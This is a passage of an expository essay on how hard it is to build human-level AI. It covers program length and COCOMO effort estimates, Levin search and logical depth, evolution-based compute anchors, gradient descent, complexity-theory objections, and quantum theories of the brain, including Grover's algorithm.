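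Hanson thought content mattered more than architecture. He sympathised with the lesson Lenat had drawn from EURISKO, that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. On this view, researchers overrated new architectures and were too willing to start from scratch. Hanson's background in economics also inclined him to this view. Economies grow mostly through a vast number of small improvements, each useful in a few places, and only rarely through one general insight. If minds are like that, strong AI is a very large job, and the teams that do it will have to share and buy one another's work.

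Yudkowsky thought that architecture mattered more. He compared people building projects like Cyc to engineers who have no idea how addition works and try to build a calculator by entering facts, such as that seven plus six is thirteen. When the calculator keeps failing on new sums, they decide that arithmetic requires an enormous database. A table of sums for every pair of numbers below a million would need 10¹² entries, while a program that adds column by column and carries the one needs about a dozen lines. Yudkowsky also thought that a symbol named "peanut butter" means nothing to a computer that can only connect it to other symbols.

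Hanson's other evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large, and the two lines separated only several million years ago. Evolution had too little time to add much new content, so a fairly small change in design must have made a very large difference to what the animal could do. His explanation was that people are much better at copying from one another. Culture could then accumulate content over thousands of generations, and an individual human starting without that content would not achieve much.

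The calculator is a good analogy for addition because every sum follows from a short rule. But you can't derive the French word for bread, or which side of the road people drive on in Japan, from a short rule. A mind has to get such facts from somewhere, however good its architecture. The two views therefore differ less about the size of the finished system than about whether people or a learning program will supply its content. If people have to enter the content by hand, then on Hanson's view strong AI would take at least thousands of person-years. If a general learner can collect it, the codebase stays small, though the whole system may be just as large.

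The DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had studied human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then beat the earlier program by 100 games to none. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that architecture matters more than content, since centuries of human Go knowledge had turned out to be unnecessary. Hanson replied that Go is a narrow task, so the result is weak evidence about general ability. Go also lets a program produce its own content by playing, and a program can't learn French vocabulary that way.

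Language models partly support both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's, but they don't support entering the content by hand. Nearly all of what a language model can do comes from text that people wrote, as Hanson would expect. Yet one general design has replaced separate hand-built programs for translating, summarising and answering questions, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

### The complexity brake

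Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for Allen, thought the obstacle to strong AI was a lack of understanding. They published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in October 2011 in answer to Kurzweil, who had predicted the singularity for 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a way to create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045.

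They called their reason for pessimism about brain science the complexity brake. In the passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, they write that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more. Kurzweil's forecasts relied on exponential growth in the tools of research. But if the tools become twice as powerful every ten years and each further step of understanding is twice as hard as the one before, the steps arrive at a constant rate.

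They were no more hopeful about building from scratch, because AI programs were brittle. A chess program couldn't apply its skill to anything else. A medical program might contain immense knowledge of the human body and still be unable to work out that a tightrope walker must have an excellent sense of balance.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, disputed Allen and Greaves's claim that evolution had individually shaped every structure in the brain. He argued that this would take far more design information than the genome can hold, and he pointed again to the repeating patterns in the cortex. He answered the charge of brittleness by citing IBM's Watson, which had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions that February and had got much of its knowledge from some 200 million pages of ordinary text.

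The reply about the genome doesn't remove the difficulty, because a short description can still be very hard to understand. Watson was a better answer, because its builders had not entered its knowledge fact by fact. But about twenty researchers had spent years fitting it to one kind of quiz question.

Other readers questioned the assumption behind Allen's argument. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, which is the idea behind Hanson's brain emulations. In the discussion thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a commenter thought Allen focused too much on replicating human intelligence, and guessed that strong AI would probably not be far off by the time a program could draw the conclusion about the tightrope walker.

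Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has since shown that engineers can build much of the ability before they understand it. They choose the network's general shape, the data and the measure of success, and training sets the weights. Nobody had to explain how the brain recognises a face or parses a sentence before machines could do both. The people who train a network don't know in detail how the result works either, so researchers have to study it afterwards, rather as biologists study an animal. Turing foresaw this when he wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often be very largely ignorant of what was going on inside. Any current language model also makes the inference about the tightrope walker.

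Parts of Allen and Greaves's argument still hold. Brain science may well be getting harder in the way they described, and the success of neural networks isn't evidence either way. Progress in deep learning could also slow, if every further gain in ability takes much more computing than the last. And 2045 is still a long way off, so their forecast could turn out right. But they can no longer claim that builders need a scientific theory of intelligence before they can make programs with a wide range of human abilities.

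### What a million lines would cost

Carmack expected tens of thousands of lines and Kurzweil a million. Software engineers have formulas for turning such figures into labour. A well-known one is the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which Barry Boehm published in 1981 after fitting it to 63 completed projects. Its basic version is

E = a × Sᵇ,

where E is the effort in person-months and S is the size of the program in thousands of lines. The numbers a and b depend on the class of project. A small, experienced team working on a familiar kind of problem has an "organic" project, with a = 2.4 and b = 1.05. An "embedded" project has to fit tight constraints, as air traffic control software does, and has a = 3.6 and b = 1.20. "Semi-detached" projects come in between, with a = 3.0 and b = 1.12. Because b is greater than 1, doubling the size more than doubles the work, since more people have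 to coordinate more parts.

For 10,000 lines in the organic class, E = 2.4 × 10^1.05 = 26.9 person-months, or 2.2 person-years. For a million lines, S is 1,000, so E = 2.4 × 1,000^1.05 = 3,390 person-months, or about 280 person-years. The table gives estimates for all three classes, including estimates for the five million lines that correspond to Turing's 10⁹ digits.

| Class of project | 10,000 lines | 1,000,000 lines | 5,000,000 lines |
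|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 2.2 person-years | 280 person-years | 1,500 person-years |
| Semi-detached | 3.3 person-years | 570 person-years | 3,500 person-years |
| Embedded | 4.8 person-years | 1,200 person-years | 8,200 person-years |

Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years is well within the range in the last column, although he based it only on his own daily output. Cyc took 2,000 person-years, more than the highest figure for a million lines.

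A large company could manage any of these totals. Boehm's formula for a project's duration gives between four and a half and five years for a million lines in every class, with an average team of about 60 people for an organic project and 270 for an embedded one. At $200,000 a person-year, the project would cost between $57 million and $240 million. Even at the embedded rate, a program would have to be about 270 million lines long to keep a thousand programmers busy for a thousand years. Program length therefore gives little support to Aaronson's few thousand years unless the program is hundreds of times longer than Kurzweil thought.

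The formula is for human programmers who already know what the program is supposed to do and roughly how. Boehm's projects were things like payroll systems and flight software. His estimates start once the requirements are settled, so they include no time for discovering how to do something that nobody has done.

Typing accounts for very little of the labour even in ordinary projects. A million lines are about 25 million keystrokes. At 200 a minute, a typist would finish in about 2,100 hours, or a little over a year, while the lowest estimate in the table is 280 person-years. In Boehm's breakdown, writing the code and testing its separate pieces takes less than half of the effort, and the rest goes into design and into making the pieces work together. Typing Cyc's 30 million assertions, at 60 keystrokes each, would have taken one typist about 75 years, and the other 1,900 or so person-years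 went mostly into working out what to type.

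## Why a short program can be hard to find

Writing a program is a search through possible programs, and their number grows exponentially with length. Kurzweil allowed 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits, for the brain. There are 2^(200,000,000) files of that size, a number with about 60 million digits. A computer that had tested 10¹⁸ files a second since the Big Bang would have tried every file of up to 117 bits, which is little more than half a line of code. A million such computers would raise that limit by only 20 bits. A quantum computer would help more, but it would still need about 2^(100,000,000) steps to search the 25-million-byte files.

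Blind search would be infeasible even if the shorter estimates are right. Chollet's 10,000 lines would compress to roughly 50 kilobytes, and there are more than 10^(120,000) files of that size.

Many different programs would presumably work, and a searcher needs only one of them. But even a trillion unrelated designs would lower the exponent by only about 40, since a trillion is about 2^40. The searcher also doesn't need the shortest program, which no general method can identify. Aaronson acknowledges in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that for most strings nobody can compute the length of the shortest description.

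The search becomes easy if the searcher can test parts of the program separately. Suppose a program of 200 million bits consists of 20 million pieces of 10 bits each, and a test shows whether each piece is right before the next one is added. Each piece has 1,024 possible values, so the whole search takes at most about 20 billion tests. At a million tests a second, that is under six hours. The program is just as long as before, but a partly correct program does measurably better than a wrong one. How hard strong AI is to find depends mostly on whether partly correct versions of its program also do measurably better.

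### Levin search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a general method for finding a program when the searcher can recognize a right answer but knows nothing else about the problem. He recalls that he was excited by Kolmogorov's work on description length and noticed that a similar construction gave a search method optimal up to a constant factor.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces Levin search with two methods, either of which might solve a problem quickly. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can alternate between them, one step at a time, and will wait at most twice as long as the faster one needs. Levin search does this with every possible program. There are infinitely many, so they can't have equal shares of the computer's time. Instead, a program p of ℓ(p) bits gets a share of 2^(−ℓ(p)). In practice the computer works in rounds. With a budget of t steps,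 it runs each program of up to log₂ t bits for t × 2^(−ℓ(p)) steps and checks any answers. If none is right, it doubles the budget and starts again.

A program with a share of 2^(−ℓ(p)) takes 2^(ℓ(p)) times as long as it would alone. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* therefore gives the total cost as at most

2^(ℓ(p)) × (running time of p + time to check its answer).

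If a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, Levin search takes about a billion steps to find it. A 40-bit program with the same running time takes about 10¹⁵. For Kurzweil's 200 million bits, the exponent is again 200 million, and the search takes roughly 2^200,000,000 times as many steps as the program itself.

The factor 2^(ℓ(p)) stays the same however large the problem gets, which is why theorists call the method optimal. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) applies the same bound to AI agents and describes the universal solver as slower by only a constant factor. This is of little help to people who want to build strong AI, because they have a single problem to solve and would face the whole slowdown. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) attributes the method's limited use in practice to this huge constant. Hutter found an algorithm that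 removes the multiplying factor but adds an even larger fixed amount of running time. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether the slowdown of such methods could grow like a power of the program's length instead of exponentially.

Levin search also needs a quick and reliable way to check each candidate program. A factory owner can check a proposed delivery schedule in seconds, but a learning program that resembled a newborn baby would fail every test of general intelligence on its first day. The program might need years of experience before it could be tested properly, and the search would have to allow that much time for every candidate.

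The exponent depends on the programming language. A language with useful routines built in can express the same program in fewer bits, and every bit saved halves the search. Chollet's library of reusable pieces is meant to exploit this. According to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Levin search has inspired practical methods that slow a search only slightly, but they are optimal only within a limited set of candidates, which someone has to choose well.

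### Short to state, long to compute

Even a known program can take very long to produce its output. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this, logical depth, which he explains in *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012). The logical depth of an object is the computing time it takes to produce the object from a description that is nearly as short as possible. In the version that Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) describe, the depth of a string x is

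depth_b(x) = the least running time of any program that outputs x and that nobody could shorten by more than b bits.

The condition on length is there because it is easy to make a program faster by making it longer. *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) points out that a program that contains x and prints it takes very little time, while the shortest program for x may take a very long time.

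A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because a program can do little better than print the list, which is quick. A table of the best move in every chess position is probably deep. A few hundred lines of code can specify it, but every known way of computing it from those lines requires working through more than 10⁴⁰ positions.

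A program for strong AI could be deep in the same way. It could be described as "the first program, in order of length, that passes the following test within the following time". If the test takes ten pages to write, the program's description length is at most a few kilobytes, even if the program itself runs to a million lines. But getting the program from this description means testing programs in order of length until one passes.

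Bennett also proposed a "slow growth law", under which complexity can increase slowly, for instance over geological time, but not quickly. Copying is an exception, so bacteria in a bottle of nutrients can multiply fast because the first bacterium already contains the result of a long history. Hanson's brain emulations would benefit from such a history too, as does a language model that learns from text written by people. Nobody has measured the depth of a mind, so the law doesn't give a minimum number of years for strong AI.

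### Evolution's search

Evolution found a program for human intelligence, but it can't have done so by enumeration. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, cite a very rough estimate by computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Even 10⁴⁰ trials would be enough to test every file only up to about 131 bits long, while the constrained part of the human genome holds more than 400 million bits. Natural selection needed so few trials because it could build on designs that partly worked. For example, an animal that can tell only light from dark has an advantage over one that can't see at all.

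David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that if a blind evolutionary process produced human intelligence, engineers can probably do it too. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this argument, one of which is that engineers could rerun evolution on a fast enough computer. They estimated that there are 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at a time. Simulating one neuron takes anywhere from one operation a second to ten billion, depending on the level of detail. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second by their count, though their own inputs give 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶, and a century of progress at the usual rate would raise that to about 10³¹.

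Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the world economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calls it the evolution anchor:

1. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶.
2. The average ancestor was tiny, with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, and performed about 10⁴ operations a second.
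3. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, so together they performed 10²⁵ operations a second.
4. Over the whole period this comes to 10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give nearly the same total as Cotra's with the neuron model that needs the least computation, and ten billion times as much with the one that needs the most. A machine that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about three quadrillion years to perform as many operations as Cotra estimates.

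Cotra thought there was about a 90 percent chance that this much computing, or less, would have been enough with the methods of 2020. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game *StarCraft II*. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, which evolution performed in a hundredth of a second at her estimated rate. If engineers searched no better than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons. AlphaStar could play only one game, so comparing it with animals overstates its ability, but evolution used about 10¹⁸ times as much computing, a gap large enough to allow for that.

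Evolution was also wasteful. It kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and much of the selection came from contests like the one between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude by avoiding this waste, but they found no good basis for choosing among these numbers.

*Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* is one of several critiques of Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* raises the most obvious problem, that she counts the computation done by the animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate the world they lived in. Evolution had a physically realistic world without having to simulate it. One reply was that an artificial system might instead play fairly simple games for an enormously long time.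 If simulating each animal's surroundings takes no more computation than simulating its worm-sized brain, the total at most doubles, but a world with realistic chemistry would make 10⁴¹ far too low.

### What if evolution was lucky?

The other version of the argument, which needs no such computer, infers from evolution's success that the problem can't be extremely hard. Shulman and Bostrom object that we would see this success however improbable it was. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The beings on that planet would still look back and find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on nearly every such planet. If intelligence is that rare, 10⁴¹ FLOP is only what one extremely lucky search used, and a search that reliably succeeded would need vastly more.

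Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as evolved intelligent beings. All of them evolved, so you can't infer how hard it was from the fact that you did. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers like you. If intelligence were common, there would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many, which outweighs any evidence biologists could find. But anyone who accepts this assumption and gives even the slightest credence to an infinite universe full of observers like us must be certain that it exists. That is a good reason not to base a forecast on the assumption.

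Under the self-sampling assumption, useful evidence has to come from things that observers wouldn't see automatically. One source is intelligence outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats such cases as unbiased evidence. They suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities is not extraordinarily hard, but they don't show that the first nervous system was easy to evolve or that a crow's brain could develop into something like ours.

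The other source is timing. Suppose that intelligence required n very improbable steps in a fixed order, and consider only the planets that completed them all within their habitable span T. The share that had finished by time t is about

(t/T)ⁿ.

People appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable span of roughly 5.5 billion years. If evolution needed seven hard steps, about a fifth of the planets that completed them all would have done so as early as Earth did (0.8⁷ = 0.21). With a hundred steps, only one in five billion would have. So evolution probably didn't depend on a long series of lucky steps. The formula doesn't limit how improbable any single step was, though, because it covers only planets that completed every step in time.

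Luck in the origin of life doesn't matter to engineers, who don't have to start from chemicals, but luck later in evolution matters more. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, as Byrnes and Hanson noted, but even a small change may have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since the two lines split. They conclude that the selection effect doesn't "cripple" the argument from evolution. That seems right, but one very hard step would be enough to support the pessimists' case.

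### Gradient descent

People who train neural networks have much better guidance than natural selection had. Let E be the network's error on some data, and let w₁, w₂, …, wₙ be its weights. The gradient is a list of n numbers, ∂E/∂w₁ to ∂E/∂wₙ, which give the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. Training repeatedly replaces every weight by

wᵢ − η × ∂E/∂wᵢ,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Weights that were pushing the error up go down a little, and the others go up.

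The obvious way to measure the gradient is to change one weight, run the network again, measure the change in error, and repeat this for every other weight. For a billion weights, that takes a billion runs. Backpropagation gets the same numbers by using the chain rule of calculus to work backwards through the network from the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network once, so the total, including that run, is about three runs' worth instead of a billion. The difference grows with the number of weights. Natural selection has nothing comparable, since an animal's death without offspring doesn't show which gene was at fault.

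A gradient exists only if small changes to the program have small effects. This is true of weights but mostly not of source code, as in Chollet's example of a plus sign that becomes a multiplication sign. A longer program can therefore be much easier to find than a shorter one. Cotra considered whether a machine could match the brain with only as many weights as the genome has bytes, about 750 million, instead of the roughly 300 trillion a conventional network would need. She doubted that researchers could quickly design anything so compact. Even if they did, she saw little evidence that current methods could search the space of such machines, and gradients might not work there at all.

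Gradient descent can also get stuck at a poor solution that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. Cotra allowed that there might be astronomically many of these poor solutions for every good one. Large networks have mostly avoided them so far, for reasons that theorists only partly understand, but success at predicting text doesn't guarantee success at every ability that people have.

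What gradient descent saves in programming it spends on arithmetic. Running a network takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the backward pass takes about four. Training a network with N weights on D tokens therefore takes roughly

6 × N × D operations.

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 300 million billion times less than Cotra's figure for evolution. GPT-3 was far from strong AI, and it had an advantage that evolution never had, because people had written its training text and each token showed the network what an intelligent writer would put next.

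Researchers have no gradient to guide their choice of the network's design, data and measure of error, so they look for good ones by reasoning, guesswork and experiment. Carmack's missing insights would belong to this part of the search. Each serious experiment requires a training run, so more computing power also lets researchers try more ideas.

### Does computational complexity stand in the way?

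Some critics argue that increasing intelligence becomes difficult too quickly for machines to advance far. The writer and computer scientist Ramez Naam assumed that designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N². An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only a mind of intelligence √2, or 1.4, about 70 percent of its own. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that the AI could copy itself and get 100 percent. Naam also assumed a fixed amount of computing, but an AI could obtain more. He was arguing against an AI that rapidly improves itself, so his argument doesn't apply to the first human-level machine, which people could spend decades building.

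A broader argument starts from NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Every known method that always solves them exactly takes drastically longer as the problems get larger. If most tasks that require intelligence are like this, even a very powerful machine will handle only slightly larger cases than people can.

Finding the shortest route through a list of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, yet Gwern notes that researchers have solved a case of that size exactly. By 2007, they also had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. NP-hardness concerns finding the perfect answer in the worst case, whereas a delivery company faces ordinary cases and can accept a nearly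 perfect answer. Similarly, finding the best possible weights for a neural network is NP-hard in general, but training can succeed without them.

Gwern also points out that faster hardware and better code can make one agent far more capable than another, even if both face the same kind of scaling. This reply is weaker, because if the computation a task needs doubles with each unit of size, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more units.

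The argument fails because it applies to people too. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, wrote that if P differs from NP, this may well limit brains as much as computers. Machines would only need imperfect rules of thumb better than the ones evolution gave us. Strong AI means matching people, so a problem that no person can solve is no obstacle to it. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, had argued that people will still have work to do because some mathematical problems will always be challenging for computers. He mentioned chess and Go as games that machines had mastered, but Gwern observes that those games are hard in the same sense that was supposed to protect mathematicians.

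Some problems stay hard for any mind. Someone trying to break a good cipher with a 128-bit key can do little better than try up to 2¹²⁸ keys, because a key with 127 correct bits produces gibberish, just as a random key does. Gwern accepts that complexity theory rules out omnipotence. Kalai suggests that an efficient program for intelligence might exist but take exponential resources to find, which would make it similar to a cipher key.

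Evolution and the training of neural networks both provide evidence against that. Animals with simpler brains than ours get along well, and networks improve gradually as they train, so partly intelligent programs are both common and useful. This doesn't prove that the improvement continues all the way to strong AI. Levin calls common sense an unreliable guide to how hard a computational problem is and thinks such judgements need proofs. Nobody has a proof either way for this problem.

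## What quantum computers would change

Some people think that no program on an ordinary computer could match the brain, because they believe the brain relies on quantum effects. Others think that an ordinary computer could run strong AI but expect it to arrive sooner with quantum computers.

A bit in an ordinary, or classical, computer is either 0 or 1, and two bits are in one of four states: 00, 01, 10 or 11. Two quantum bits, or qubits, can be in a superposition of all four, with a number called an amplitude for each. Measuring the qubits gives only one of the four states, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative, so two ways of reaching the same result can cancel out, and a quantum algorithm is a way of making the wrong answers cancel. Without that cancellation, measuring a machine that holds every possible answer in superposition gives a random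 one.

### Does the brain compute with quantum effects?

Penrose needed a place in the brain where a quantum state could survive long enough to affect thought. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. According to their theory, which they call orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, molecules of the protein tubulin enter a superposition of two shapes. Each shape puts the molecule's mass in a slightly different place. Penrose thinks that gravity makes such a superposition collapse after a time

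t = ħ / E_G,

where E_G is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements. Each collapse is supposed to be a moment of conscious experience. The more molecules take part, the larger E_G is and the sooner the collapse comes. As Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, explain, the theory first set t at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. That takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, as many as a few thousand neurons contain. Since 2014 its supporters have also used 10⁻⁷ seconds, which takes about 10¹⁵ tubulins but requires the superposition to last for much less time.

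The surroundings usually destroy a superposition long before gravity could. If a passing molecule bounces off one arrangement differently from the other, its path becomes a record of which arrangement it met, and the amplitudes can no longer cancel. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) calls this process, known as decoherence, the key challenge in building a quantum computer. A brain is warm and wet, so it lacks the strong cooling and shielding that engineers use to limit decoherence in their machines.

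The physicist Max Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long superpositions in the brain would last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions move through its membrane. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, those ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell, and a collision with any one of them would destroy it. A single ion would stay in superposition for some 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, and a million ions for a millionth of that, or 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Firing takes about a millisecond. For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink in the electrical polarization that travels along the tube, and calculated that its superposition would last 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech, by his estimate, take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so both superpositions are too short-lived by more than ten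 orders of magnitude. He added that a better protected quantum process elsewhere in the brain would not help, because it would decohere as soon as it communicated with the neurons.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*. They accepted Tegmark's conclusion about neurons but objected that Orch OR does not involve his kink. Tegmark had assumed that the two positions in the superposition were at least 24 nanometres apart. In Orch OR, atomic nuclei shift only by about their own width, some seven orders of magnitude less, and superpositions last longer when the separation is smaller. They also pointed out that in Tegmark's formula superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, when they should become shorter-lived. With their corrections, the superposition would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. If gel and ordered layers of water around the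 microtubules gave extra protection, it could last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds.

*Quantum Models of Mind* repeats the calculation after this reply and gets 10⁻⁹ seconds with one model of the surroundings and 10⁻¹⁶ with another. The published estimates for microtubules thus differ by a factor of up to 10¹⁵, and only the longest, which need several favourable assumptions, reach the timescale of thought. The very small shift that lengthens the estimate is also a problem for the theory, because it is hard to see how a cell could use such a shift to store anything. A nucleus is less than a ten-thousandth as wide as an atom, and the atoms of a warm protein jiggle over much larger distances than that.

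Supporters now rely more on experiments. Wiest (2025) argues in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* that anaesthetic gases act on microtubules and that quantum effects occur there at room temperature. Ma and Wang review much of this evidence. In isolated microtubules, energy absorbed from light moves about 6.6 nanometres along the tube, which simple classical hopping does not easily explain, and anaesthetics shorten the distance. Rats given a drug that stabilizes microtubules were harder to anaesthetize, and a study of mice found broadly similar results. Another group scanned the brains of conscious people and found signals in time with the heartbeat, which it interpreted as quantum entanglement. A critic replied that the brain's pulsing with each heartbeat could produce similar signals, and no independent team has published a replication.

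None of this comes close to showing that neurons compute with qubits. 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin unit. Microtubules also do ordinary work in neurons, such as carrying supplies, so a drug that affects them could change how anaesthesia works for entirely classical reasons. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a 2026 review, reports that nobody has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules in a living organism. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes a fairer test than most, which is to check whether ordinary clinical doses of anaesthetics reversibly weaken the microtubules' cooperative light signals, and whether higher doses weaken them more.

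The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a different site, the nuclei of phosphorus atoms inside small clusters of calcium phosphate. Nuclear spins interact so weakly with their surroundings that he thinks they could stay in superposition for seconds or longer. If they matter to consciousness, a form of calcium with nuclear spin should act differently from one without it. Ma and Wang describe an experiment in which both forms reversed anaesthesia that had been deepened in mice, with no significant difference between them.

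### Running a quantum brain on a classical computer

Even if the brain were a quantum computer, a classical computer could in principle simulate it by storing every amplitude and updating them all at each step. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes, which take up about 17 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes each. Each extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so 300 qubits have far too many for any classical computer to store. Other methods need far less memory because they add up the contributions to a result one at a time, but they still take exponentially long.

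The simulator is a short program of a few hundred lines. If the brain were a quantum computer, the argument for a finite program would therefore still hold and the program would be hardly any longer, but it might be far too slow to use. Penrose's claim that no program could match the brain depends on physics that even a quantum computer could not compute.

A useful program also wouldn't have to work the way the brain does. The philosopher David Pearce disagrees about complex real-world tasks that require binding separate features into a single perception, which he thinks the brain does by quantum means. He predicts that classical computers will never perform such tasks efficiently. But classical machines already combine colour, shape and movement when they recognize a red car moving to the left. Pearce could answer that they do so without a unified experience, but strong AI requires only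 the ability, not consciousness. If some ability did need quantum computing, engineers could in principle add a quantum processor.

### Grover's algorithm

The best-known reason to expect quantum computers to help with AI is an algorithm that Lov Grover, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, published in 1996. It finds the right item among N when the only way to recognize it is to test it.

With four items, the machine begins with an amplitude of 1/2 for each. It applies the test to the superposition so as to reverse the sign of the marked item's amplitude, and the amplitudes become 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. Their average is 1/4. The machine then reflects each amplitude a about the average, replacing it with 2 × 1/4 − a. The amplitudes of the three unmarked items become 0 and that of the marked item becomes 1, so a measurement is certain to find the marked item after a single test. A classical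 search would need 2.25 tests on average.

For larger N, each round adds only about 2/√N to the marked amplitude at first, so the search takes about

(π/4) × √N

rounds. With a million items that is 785 rounds, compared with an average of 500,000 classical tests. The machine has to stop at the right moment, because further rounds make the marked amplitude shrink again.

No quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better at this task. Charles Bennett, who proposed logical depth, proved this with Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani. Consider any algorithm that performs T tests, and run it on a list with nothing marked. At each test, the squares of the amplitudes it gives to the N items add up to at most 1. Over the whole run they add up to at most T, so at least one item gets no more than T/N. By a standard inequality, the amplitudes for that item add up to at most

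√(T × T/N) = T/√N.

When the algorithm runs again with that item marked, its final state can differ from the earlier one by at most twice this sum. If T is much smaller than √N, the difference is too small for a measurement to detect reliably, so the algorithm usually misses the item.

The proof covers only searches where testing candidates is the only source of information. Some problems have structure that a quantum computer can exploit. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers exponentially faster than any known classical method. Nobody has found such structure in the search for an intelligent program.

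### Searching for a program with it

For a program of 25 million bytes, Kurzweil's figure, Grover's algorithm halves the exponent, from 2^(200,000,000) tests to about 2^(100,000,000), a number with 30 million digits. A quantum computer running 10¹⁸ tests a second since the Big Bang would have covered files of up to about 236 bits, a little more than one line of code, compared with 117 bits for a classical computer.

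Extra machines help less than they would in a classical search. If k quantum computers split the files equally, each searches N/k files in about √(N/k) rounds. A million of them are therefore only a thousand times as fast as one.

Testing the candidate programs is a further problem, because a program that learns like a child might need years of experience before anyone could judge it. Grover's algorithm would have to run all the candidates through those years in superposition, without letting any information about them escape. No human teacher could talk to them during that time, so the quantum computer would also have to simulate the teacher and the rest of the candidates' world.

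Searching for a program is much easier if it can be built up piece by piece, but a quantum computer then helps less. For a program of 20 million separately testable pieces of 10 bits each, a classical search takes up to 20 billion tests, while Grover's algorithm needs about 25 rounds a piece, or 500 million rounds. At a million tests or rounds a second, that would cut the time from under six hours to about eight minutes. The quadratic speed-up is therefore convenient but not essential for this kind of search, and it is far too small to make a blind search practical.

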